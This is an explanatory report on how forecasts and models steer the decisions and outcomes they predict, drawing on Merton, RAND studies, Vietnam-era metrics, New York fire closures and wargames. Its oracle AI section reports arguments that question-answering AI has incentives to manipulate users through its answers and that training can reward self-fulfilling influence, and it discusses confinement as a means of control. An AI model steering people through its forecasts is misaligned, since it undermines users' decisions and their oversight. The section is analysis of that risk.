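# How predictive advisory systems steer the decisions they inform

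## How a forecast can change the decision and outcome it describes

An advisory predictor is a model, game or AI system that forecasts outcomes for a person who decides what to do. Banks use them to predict which borrowers will default, hospitals use them to predict which patients will return after discharge, and armies use wargames to see how a campaign might go. A loan officer, doctor or commander formally makes the decision, but the forecast can change what that person decides, and sometimes it changes the event it predicts. Both kinds of change count as steering here, whether or not anyone intended them.

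The idea that a forecast can change what it describes predates computers. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace it to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and the philosopher Karl Popper wrote of the "Oedipus effect" in 1957. Machine-learning researchers now use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change the outcomes or data they are about.

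### Influence through the person who decides

A user may defer to the forecast, or may anchor on it by starting from its number and adjusting too little. A budget office that receives a cost estimate of $40 million will argue over $38 million or $45 million and may never consider $80 million. A user may also consider only the options shown. For example, a planner who orders forecasts for three sites will usually choose one of the three.

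The weight people give a forecast need not depend on how good it is. King and Mertens list reasons why someone might treat a prediction as credible, and few of them concern evidence. The presentation may be persuasive or the conclusion welcome. Other people may already rely on the forecast, or it may be the only one available. An office procedure may also require a prediction. This list is conceptual; measurements come from experiments on automation bias, the habit of following wrong machine advice or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

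An accurate forecast can also mislead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The correct answer may be yes, because a downturn that began before the elections would help the Democrats win and then persist. A voter who concludes from this answer that electing Democrats would harm the economy has mistaken correlation for causation, and checking the forecast's accuracy later will not reveal the mistake.

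The economist Tim Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think a problem through together. People who get a forecast from a machine miss that exercise.

A forecast can change a decision without affecting the event it predicts. A farmer who reads a rain forecast may harvest early, but that doesn't affect whether it rains, so anyone can later check whether the forecast was right.

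### Influence through the outcome

That comparison is much less informative when the event depends on people who have heard the forecast. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) explains the mechanism with a bank run. In 1932 a bank is flourishing, and a large part of its assets is liquid. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the queues bring more depositors, and the bank becomes insolvent. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter.

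The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out that the bank is invented. The story therefore shows how a belief could make itself true, but it is not evidence of how often this happens. Merton also defined the term narrowly, requiring the belief to be false at first and to become true through the behaviour it evokes. This report uses the term more broadly for any prediction that helps make itself true, including one that had a fair chance of coming true anyway.

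Merton saw that someone whose false prediction brings about its own fulfilment can cite the actual course of events as proof. King and Mertens extend the point to automated systems, where a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal, so nothing prompts the people who run a model to look for a mistake or the retraining procedure to correct one.

In a footnote, Merton called the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. For example, a navigation service might forecast a 40-minute delay on a bridge at five o'clock, leading so many drivers to take the tunnel that the bridge is nearly empty. The forecast would be scored as badly wrong, even though it was a sound estimate of what would have happened if nobody had seen it. It would still have been useful, at least to the drivers who would otherwise have been stuck on the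 bridge.

In medicine, a prediction can prevent the outcome it describes or help cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, compares two kinds of hospital model. One flags patients at high risk of readmission. Staff then arrange follow-up care, which keeps the patient well and makes the prediction wrong. The other estimates the chance of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. A hospital that ranked the two models by accuracy alone could therefore prefer the one that did harm.

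A forecast sometimes changes the record of an event while hardly changing the event itself. King and Mertens describe police departments that send extra patrols to places where software forecasts crime. More officers record more crime there, so the forecast comes true in the statistics even if the amount of crime has not changed.

The two routes often operate one after the other. In the Oak School experiment of 1968, which King and Mertens use as their main example, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified children about to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had picked the children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, those children showed significantly greater gains in IQ than the rest. Because the choice was random, only the teachers' expectations systematically separated the two groups. Later reviewers have cautioned against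 overstating the size of the effect.

### Unintended and rewarded steering

Merton's depositors want their savings back, and none of them is trying to close the bank. A lender can similarly help cause a default that nobody intended or gains from. When its model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely, and the lender loses money if the borrower defaults.

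In other cases, someone does gain from a forecast's influence. Fybish and Susnjak describe "performative power", a concept Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced to measure how far a firm can change people's behaviour. A firm with a lot of it can use predictive models to steer people towards whatever is most profitable for the firm. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, makes the related point that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. People already bet money on AI forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. A company that traded on its forecasts and also published them would profit whenever readers moved events, or just prices, in favour of its bets.

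One way to distinguish rewarded steering from unintended steering is to ask whether the system's training score or its owner's income would fall if the same forecasts had no effect on people. If either would fall, the arrangement rewards steering. A training procedure that keeps the highest-scoring version of a model favors versions whose influence raises their scores, even if the system has no intentions and no engineer has noticed the influence. Unintended steering is not reinforced in this way, but it can do as much damage in a given case, as the mortality model shows.

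### Four meanings of "neutral"

People may mean quite different things when they call a predictor neutral, and a system can be neutral in one sense but far from neutral in another.

*No stake in the outcome.* Neither the system's training nor its owner's earnings depend on which outcome occurs. A weather service has no stake in whether it rains. A firm that has bet on a bank's collapse fails this test even if every forecast it publishes about the bank is honest.

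Suppose depositors believe whatever a respected forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If the forecaster announces that it will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would prove correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to announce. (Mathematicians call a forecast that is still correct after its announcement a fixed point.) The choice must depend on something else, perhaps a preference or only the order in which a program tries out answers, and it decides whether the bank fails even if the forecaster has no stake in the outcome.

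Before the readmission model produces a number, somebody has to choose the question, the options, the measure and the default. The hospital could ask which patients will come back, or which patients a follow-up visit would keep at home, and the two lists will differ. It could compare a follow-up visit with a phone call or with a longer stay. If it measures only readmissions, a patient who dies at home counts as a success. It also has to decide what happens to a patient whose score nobody reads. These choices can be more or less fair to the people affected, but it is hard to see how anyone could avoid making them.

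A forecast with *no influence at all* would leave the user's decision and its outcome exactly as they would have been without it. Such a forecast would be useless as advice. Suppose a town on a river floods one year in five, and sandbags cost $1 million a year to put out and prevent $10 million of damage in a flood. Without a forecast, the town does best to put them out every year, since never using them would cost an average of $2 million a year in damage. With a perfect forecast, it puts them out only in flood years, at an average cost of $200,000 a year. The whole $800,000 saving comes from the dry years, when the forecast changes what the town does.

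Decision theorists write the value of a forecast *s* to someone choosing an action *a* with payoff *U* as

E_s[ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a).

If the same action is best whatever the forecast, the two terms are equal and the forecast is worth nothing to the decision. Apart from any comfort it gives, a forecast that confirms a plan has value only because a different forecast would have changed the plan. A predictor can sometimes meet the weaker condition of changing the decision without affecting the event it forecasts, as with rain and comets. Meeting even that condition would defeat the purpose of the readmission model, because the hospital bought it to prevent readmissions.

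### Oracle AI

Researchers who worried about very powerful AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, took an interest in question-answering systems. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from the premise that AI could go well beyond human intelligence, and that such a system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Because getting the goals right had proved harder than expected, the paper examines oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom.

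Oracles, machines that answer questions, were attractive because people keep control of everything except the answer. They can confine the machine physically, restrict which questions anyone may ask, and decide what to do with the reply. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", which carry out commands, and "sovereigns", which act on an open-ended mandate. He noted that operators could use even an untrustworthy oracle for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and could compare the answers of several oracles. He also thought an oracle would give only limited protection against operators who used it foolishly.

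Critics doubted that the restriction removes goals. The Alignment Forum's version of *Oracle AI* relays an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that, because few of the many possible beliefs are correct, anything that arrives at correct ones must be running a process that selects for them, and that process already has a goal. This shows that an oracle selects among beliefs, but does not by itself show that it selects among futures. A system can aim at a correct answer about Halley's comet without any tendency to try to move the comet. The objection has much more force in the case of the bank, where giving an answer also brings about the outcome. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) went further and warned that most oracle designs would have an incentive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. Later proposals, including Yoshua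 Bengio's Scientist AI, try to build a predictor that has no goals.

Confinement addresses what a machine could do directly, but both routes of influence begin when somebody reads an answer, and an oracle exists to provide answers.

### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

For most of this history the oracle was a thought experiment, but AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people do. AFP reported in October 2026, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI systems had taken the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that is open to people and machines. No AI had won the cup before, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). As recently as the summer 2025 cup, an entry built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news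 search came 37th of 551, by the count in *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest result does not prove that the two groups are equally good, and four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot.

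A third measure, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. On its scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering "50 per cent" to everything scores 50. Harford reports 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 68.9 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. This comparison needs a larger caveat than the other two, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so it depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Both scores are also far below 100, so even a system that matches the best human forecasters fails to foresee a great deal.

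Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen. A decision maker more often needs to know what will happen *if* the government passes a law or a company closes a plant, and AI systems look weaker on such conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested this about a year ago and found AI systems significantly worse at them. Specialists told Alexander in November 2026 that they thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. At least three companies nevertheless sell conditional forecasts. Price and speed help explain the demand. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander notes, while an AI system will answer almost any question immediately.

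People will use cheap forecasts for many decisions they previously made without any, including decisions that determine whether the forecast comes true. When the company FutureSearch let Alexander try its system, he tested it on a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The project's success depends partly on whether donors keep funding it and whether owners refit their buildings to clean the air. If those people consult the same forecaster and it gives the project a low chance of success, some of them will decide not to spend the money.

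## Case records from operations research and systems analysis

Governments have taken computed advice on large decisions since the 1940s, and a few of those decisions left detailed records. The earliest records come from operations research, the use of scientific methods to choose among possible operations. *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955) describes a typical problem from the Second World War, which was to choose a formation for bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. Analysts could treat the aircraft, bombs and targets as fixed, and the best formation was obviously the one that lost the fewest aircraft for a given amount of destruction.

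After the war, analysts applied similar methods to military forces that would not exist for another ten years, and called the work systems analysis. They could now take very little as given, and somebody had to choose the measure of success.

### RAND's atomic bombing study

The US Army Air Forces set up RAND in December 1945 to advise on future weapons. One of its first large projects compared ways of attacking the Soviet Union with atomic bombs. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, reconstructs what happened to the project.

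Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the Eighth Air Force during the war, took charge in 1947 and tried to put every part of an atomic attack into equations. The project kept growing, and some parts fitted the evidence badly. In one theoretical duel, the interceptor had a 60 per cent chance of shooting down the bomber, but in comparable positions during the war the figure had been 2 per cent. In 1949 RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, pressed the team for usable results, and Paxson narrowed the question to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in a single opening strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed four-year budget.

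The report of March 1950 covered at least 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. Paxson ranked them by damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. The first two ratios favoured a bomber weighing about 107,000 pounds, and the third favoured one of about 170,000 pounds. The Soviet defences and American bombs were the same in both cases, so the difference came only from the choice of denominator.

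Turboprops, propeller aircraft with turbine engines, scored better than jets on all three ratios. They were cheap, had a long range, and performed just well enough to reach Soviet industry once. Because the study covered a single strike, it didn't count the further missions a returning bomber could fly.

The Air Force rejected the recommendation. General George Kenney of the Air University complained to the chief of staff about "budget" bombers, and his staff argued that jets would do better if the Air Force had more money or if the study counted later missions. President Truman had proposed a limit of $14.3 billion on defence spending for fiscal year 1950, but North Korea invaded the South three months after Paxson finished the study, and the Defense Department's budget authority for fiscal 1951 exceeded $47 billion. Hitch later worked out how fragile such studies are. If an analyst makes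 ten independent best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 per cent.

On this record, Paxson's model had almost no influence on the choice of bomber. The Air Force had settled on an all-jet B-52 in October 1948 and ordered 87 B-47 jets the next month. CSBA thinks the Air Force was right to reject the turboprop and treats the B-52's long service as vindication, although that service cannot show how a larger fleet of cheaper aircraft would have performed in the 1950s. The study had more effect on how the Air Force argued. Its officers quickly adopted systems analysis, partly because the appearance of scientific rigour helped them compete with the Navy for money.

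### The criterion problem

In the January 1951 paper *What Is the Best System?*, Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, and five colleagues described the general difficulty of comparing weapons. Ideally, an analyst would subtract a weapon's losses and spending from everything it achieves, and pick the weapon with the largest remainder. But there is no accepted way to subtract dead aircrew from destroyed factories, so the analyst has to use a substitute measure, and different measures lead to different choices of weapon. RAND's economists called the choice of measure the criterion problem.

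*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) explains why a stand-in for the real goal is always imperfect. Even a company that wants only profit cannot trace how each delivery method will affect its profits for years ahead, so it might look for the cheapest way to deliver parts within 48 hours. McKean illustrates the danger with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judged his own speed by his distance from the car he was chasing. When the car sped away at 120 miles an hour, he thought his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

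McKean later used an invented example, quoted by CSBA, to show the error that ratios like Paxson's cause. One bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion, and another destroys 200 targets for $50 billion. The first destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second only 4, so anyone who maximises the ratio buys the first, even if destroying only 10 targets would lose the war.

Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually chose a criterion by adopting "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". A faster computer would not have helped them choose a better one. Two years later he accepted that many problems have no single right criterion, because decision makers want different things. He advised analysts to report their results conditionally: if you want an air force that can do A, buy this system, and if you want B,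 buy that one. This leaves the choice between A and B to the decision maker, but the analyst still decides which possibilities to report.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Paxson's targets had no influence over his figures. In Vietnam, some of the people whose work the numbers measured also supplied the numbers.

American strategy in Vietnam rested on attrition, which meant killing enemy troops faster than they could be replaced, and on pacification, which meant bringing the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes the Hamlet Evaluation System as one of the reporting systems that policy makers and generals created to track both. It began in 1967 as a population database with monthly surveys, and *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) notes that it was highly controversial even then.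 The system graded present conditions and made no forecast, but officials read a rising total as a sign of how the war would go.

The system's *Glossary* records that district senior advisers, the Americans attached to each South Vietnamese district, filled in the questionnaires. In the first version, the adviser scored each hamlet on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. The average became a letter grade from A (best) to E, so a new school could make up for a weak militia. Hamlets under Viet Cong control received a V. Officials counted everyone in A, B and C hamlets as living in relative security.

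An adviser might have dozens of hamlets to grade every month, more than he could inspect, so he relied heavily on the South Vietnamese district chief, who had his own reasons to report progress. The adviser was also grading his own and his predecessors' work. In late 1968 the grade became a target when American and South Vietnamese leaders launched a campaign to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to at least a C within three months. That gave local officials a reason to choose hamlets already close to a C and to move on once they had reached it. A rise in the number of C hamlets might then reflect better security or only how officials had chosen the hamlets.

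The designers introduced a revised system at the start of the 1970s. Advisers now answered detailed factual questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer calculated the grade using weights the advisers did not know. This made it harder for an adviser to aim for a particular letter grade, although he could still slant his answers.

Late in 1967, Johnson administration officials trying to persuade the public that the war was going well cited the hamlet totals, which put about two-thirds of the population in relative security. The Tet offensive, a wave of attacks on South Vietnamese cities, began at the end of January 1968. The total fell, then recovered and passed 90 per cent in the early 1970s. South Vietnam collapsed in 1975 under a conventional invasion by the North Vietnamese army, a danger that the hamlet grades did not measure.

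The grades steered effort between hamlets, since the 1968 campaign used them to select its targets. It is much harder to find a large decision in Washington that they changed. In 1967 officials seem to have used the grades mainly to defend a policy they already had.

The grades still had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later study of the same data, found that killings of civilians varied with which side controlled an area, much as existing theories predicted. Invented grades would probably not have produced that pattern, though the figures for killings and for control came from the same reporting system. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, urged commanders in Afghanistan to adopt a similar system because their own measures focused too heavily on enemy activity.

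### New York's fire companies

Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the fire department's resources hardly grew. The city and RAND formed the New York City-RAND Institute to work on this and other problems. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes this history partly from first-hand experience, since Peter Kolesar belonged to the fire project along with Warren Walker, Jan Chaiken and Edward Ignall.

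The city wanted fire companies to reduce deaths and damage. But deaths are rare, and it is difficult to estimate how many more would result from closing one firehouse. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses this difficulty and the use of internal performance measures as stand-ins for overall results. The project's main stand-in was response time.

The analysts estimated it in two steps. The first gives the average distance *D* that an engine travels to a fire:

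D ≈ c √(A / n)

Here *A* is the area of the district, *n* is the average number of companies free to respond, and *c* is a constant that depends on factors such as the street layout. The second step converts distance into travel time. Nobody in the department knew how fast engines travelled, so the team timed them, over the objections of the firefighters' union. Some of the stopwatches were thrown against firehouse walls. In 1975 the team combined both steps in a "siting model", which estimated the response time to every alarm box in a region and used past alarm frequencies.

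Suppose two districts have the same area, but one has 16 free companies and the other has 4. By the formula, losing one company lengthens the average trip by about 3 per cent in the first district and 15 per cent in the second, where trips were already twice as long. Closing a company in the first district adds less total travel unless that district has more than nine times as many alarms. Cities tend to put firehouses close together where fires are common, so a planner who tries to minimize added travel may often end up closing companies in places with many fires, which matters for the later dispute.

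The result also depends on how busy the companies are. If a district has 16 companies but 8 are usually out at fires, closing one leaves 7 free instead of 8, and the average trip grows by about 7 per cent. An analyst who underestimated the workload would therefore underestimate how much the closure lengthens trips.

A city also has to weigh minimising its overall average response time against the fairness of giving every district a similar one. Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, built a model that let managers set this trade-off themselves, and Jersey City and Tacoma used it. The model didn't solve the criterion problem, but managers could at least see the choice they were making.

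In November 1972 New York disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others, according to the project team's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. A severe budget crisis followed, and by 1974 the mayor's office was asking for more closings. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978, with 10 companies permanently disbanded. The trade magazine Fire Engineering (2012) reports that 35 companies were cut between 1972 and 1975. The counts may differ partly because of how they treat companies that moved or later reopened.

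The magazine took its figure from Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closings. They found that the city had generally removed companies from areas with many fires, and they argued that the cuts helped set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next. The introduction to *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) blames much of the burning of the South Bronx on cuts recommended by the institute and the federal housing department, and calls the reasoning for the cuts "flimsy pseudoscience". Joe Flood's book *The Fires* also blames RAND, though its subtitle credits the people responsible with "the best of intentions". *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires* (Halbur, 2010) summarises the book as arguing that RAND suggested cuts to save money and that these led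 to deadly fires in the city's poorest neighbourhoods.

Chaiken and colleagues argued with the Wallaces in *Management Science* in 1980. As Green and Kolesar present the analysts' case, the budget forced the closings, and the models identified the ones likely to do the least harm. Green and Kolesar concede that many other considerations affected the decisions, "some overtly political", and report that the strength of the analysis helped the city defeat lawsuits from the union and the affected neighbourhoods. The models therefore had a larger role in the closings than the budget argument suggests, since without them a court might have stopped some.

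Politics had also narrowed the options. Alarms peaked in the evening, but the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock. The analysts devised several ways to match staffing to demand, and the union defeated all of them. In Trenton, New Jersey, politics overrode a model completely. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, 2018) describes an analysis showing that the city could have better protection with fewer fire companies. The mayor dropped the plan at the last moment, in an election year.

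Most plausibly, the budget determined that New York would close companies after 1974, and the models influenced which ones, subject to changes by officials. The evidence for the Wallaces' further claim, that the closings caused many of the fires, is harder to assess because the city also cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five in 1975, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The siting model could not have settled the matter, because it used past alarm frequencies. If slower responses let fires spread and drove residents out of a neighbourhood, more empty buildings would have been left to burn. The model's travel times could then have been accurate even though the decision it supported led to more fires.

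### The limits of case records

Analysts and historians write about triumphs and disasters, and few write up a report that an official skimmed and forgot. When RAND's Edward Quade needed an example to teach systems analysis in 1964, he chose Albert Wohlstetter's 1954 study of bomber bases, which had made the bomber force more secure and saved the Air Force about $1 billion in construction. The New York City-RAND Institute's fire project won three prizes, and critics later blamed it for burning down the Bronx. The institute's early work for the New York police was almost forgotten, and we know about it mainly because some of the same analysts later described it. Famous cases can therefore show that a model influenced a decision, but we can't use them to estimate how often models do so.

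The case records also lack a comparison group. New York went through its budget crisis only once, and it used the models. Measuring how much the models influenced the closings would require knowing which firehouses officials would have closed without them. The next best evidence would be a ranked list from before the officials made their changes, which would at least separate the analysts' choices from the politicians'.

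Many of the people who describe how much the analysis influenced decisions had a reason to exaggerate or play down its role. The estimate that the fire project saved New York $5 million a year comes from the team's application for a management-science prize, where showing a large influence was an advantage. Once people blamed the closings for the fires, the same analysts had good reason to emphasise the role of the mayor's budget. The fire department, their client, had similar incentives. Green and Kolesar recall that it took the credit or let RAND take the blame, whichever suited it.

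Even a candid witness may be unable to separate a model's influence from that of existing beliefs. Hitch reports that RAND analysts once found that interceptor aircraft carried far too little armament, and that adding more would raise the defence's power to destroy bombers by nearly half. The Air Force changed its doctrine only after it saw the analysis, but Hitch was sure that some officers had already reached the same conclusion on their own. The analysis may have changed their superiors' minds, or it may have given those officers the backing they needed to win an existing argument.

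## Case records from military wargames

RAND's bomber study represented Soviet defences as a set of numbers, whereas in a wargame a person commands the other side and tries to win. The analyst and game designer Peter Perla defines a wargame in *So a Wargamer and a Black Swan Walk into a Bar* (2008) as a model of warfare in which human players' decisions shape events, and events shape the players' next decisions. By that definition, a computer simulation without human players isn't a wargame, however detailed it is.

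### How a wargame produces a result

In American games, Blue is usually the United States and its allies, and Red is the enemy. On each move the players say what their forces will do, and umpires, known as Control, determine what happens. Robert Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, distinguishes rigidly assessed games from freely assessed ones. In a rigidly assessed game, the umpires follow fixed rules and look up the result of each battle in a table, often after rolling dice. In a freely assessed game, they use their judgement and may work backwards from a result the sponsor needs. If the sponsor needs Blue ashore by Wednesday, Control decides which battles Blue must have won by then. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks a freely assessed game can still expose defects in a plan, but that nobody can use it to find out who would win.

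Fixed rules can also produce a strange result. In one game at the college, a small Red force scored a hit only when it rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It hit five times in a row and badly damaged a larger Blue fleet. The chance of five straight hits was about 3 in 10,000. Such a run would hardly affect the overall results of a thousand plays, but organisers usually play a wargame once.

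Players also take more risks when nobody can die. Rubel recalls that Blue players in Cold War games often lost their amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions.

### Whether wargames predict

Perla argues that nobody can repeat a wargame and change only the random numbers, because even the same players will have learned something from the first game. He compares a single game to one run of a psychological experiment. Rubel holds that a game can at best indicate what might happen and what might cause it. In his view, no game can predict the result of a war, because too many small accidents affect it.

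The Dupuy Institute's *Peter Perla on Prediction* (2019) reports that Perla once told the military historian Trevor Dupuy that analysts couldn't even predict the Super Bowl, and Dupuy asked what, in that case, they were all doing. But in 2017 Perla told a conference that people play wargames to "make more accurate predictions" and so make better decisions. His two positions are compatible if the players make the predictions. An officer who has played against a clever Red commander may forecast the enemy's next move better, even though the game's outcome is a poor forecast of the war.

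Sponsors often draw conclusions from how a wargame ends, even when the game can't support them. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, Blue had to act very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small Control cell played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, quickly approved aggressive decisions. Blue struck first and won an overwhelming victory, and the official judgement was that networked, high-speed command was a very good thing. Rubel thinks the game could not support that judgement because it simulated the government so unrealistically.

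A game can also influence people through the experience of playing it. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that players live through a story and absorb its lessons much as they would absorb real experience, "for good or ill". As an example of a story's influence, they cite President Clinton, who read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, at about the time the White House ran a wargame on the subject in 1998. He then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. By one account, the novel affected him more than everything he had learned from official sources. Since a novel isn't evidence of how likely an attack is, a vivid game could presumably change a budget even if it was unrealistic.

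### Midway, 1942

In early May 1942, senior Japanese commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse an attack on Midway that the navy had been planning since February. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome ran the game as chief umpire. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

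Ugaki had a reasonable case for cutting the hits to three. The bombers in the game flew from land, and in the real battle the B-17s based on Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the carriers and hit none of them. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. The lower count was therefore closer to what the land-based bombers achieved. The return of the *Kaga* is harder to defend, because a staff planning several operations in a row needs to know whether losses in the first would prevent the later ones.

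Accounts of the game disagree. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, and the umpire ruled his actions "impossible". If this version is right, the Japanese staff threw out an accurate warning about American plans, which is much worse than throwing out an unlikely dice roll. No records of the game survive. The museum traces the story of the nine hits to one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and published his account in 1951. Fuchida was wrong about other things and falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

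Fuchida also wrote that Ugaki frequently overruled the umpires and that every operation in the games went without the slightest difficulty. If that is true, the staff adjusted the games' results to fit a plan it had already chosen. The ruling on the carriers is weak evidence for this, because a fair umpire might have made the same ruling.

### The SIGMA games, 1962-1967

The Pentagon's SIGMA games gave officials an unwelcome result about Vietnam, but most of them went ahead anyway. The Joint Staff ran the series from 1962 to 1967, with players including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force's General Curtis LeMay. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) records a game played from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players each and free adjudication. The agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) covers a week in July 1965 with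 less senior players, from lieutenant colonels to major generals and their civilian counterparts.

Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the wargames' results hardly varied, although the scenarios, rules and players did. Blue, the American team, tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up and failed. The lesson recorded in 1962 was that American troops, once sent in, "will be there for some time".

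*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a Los Angeles Times article, describes a game held in the late summer of 1964, which former State Department official Robert Johnson recounted to the newspaper. General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which responded to American bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever. The article doesn't name the game, but the game's date and Wheeler's role fit the SIGMA series.

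According to a Hoover Institution event report (2024), the games predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang, and indicated that it might need 500,000 troops. Predicting the dates is less impressive than it looks, because the players included officials who were helping to decide whether and when to escalate. Wheeler's team also correctly predicted how much punishment Hanoi would accept, which those officials did not control. But this was one American general's guess about the North Vietnamese leadership, and an equally experienced officer might have guessed the opposite.

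Schneider and Ganz report that the games led the CIA's director, John McCone, and the under secretary of state, George Ball, to lose confidence in bombing and escalation. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was contemplating air strikes "in the face of a recently played war game". LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the results. Critics complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought they put too much emphasis on human emotions and too little on rational calculations of damage.

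It isn't clear whether President Johnson saw the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went beyond McNamara. Robert Johnson, who had organised the study, told Kempster that the president had probably read them. He was well placed to know, but he also had some motive to believe that the president had read his work.

Even a president who read and believed the results might have gone ahead. The task force that ran the 1964 study couldn't suggest another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory, and officials would not accept a negotiated settlement that they expected to lead to one. The historian Mark Moyar argued at the Hoover event that the president expected the war to be awful but thought the alternative was far worse. SIGMA influenced a few of its players and apparently did not steer American policy, but some of the people who escalated the war may have considered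 its warning.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. More than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with better information and precise strikes.

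Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red force. It attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated a simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Van Riper later called the exercise rigged. The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for his account, and then declassified part of that account.

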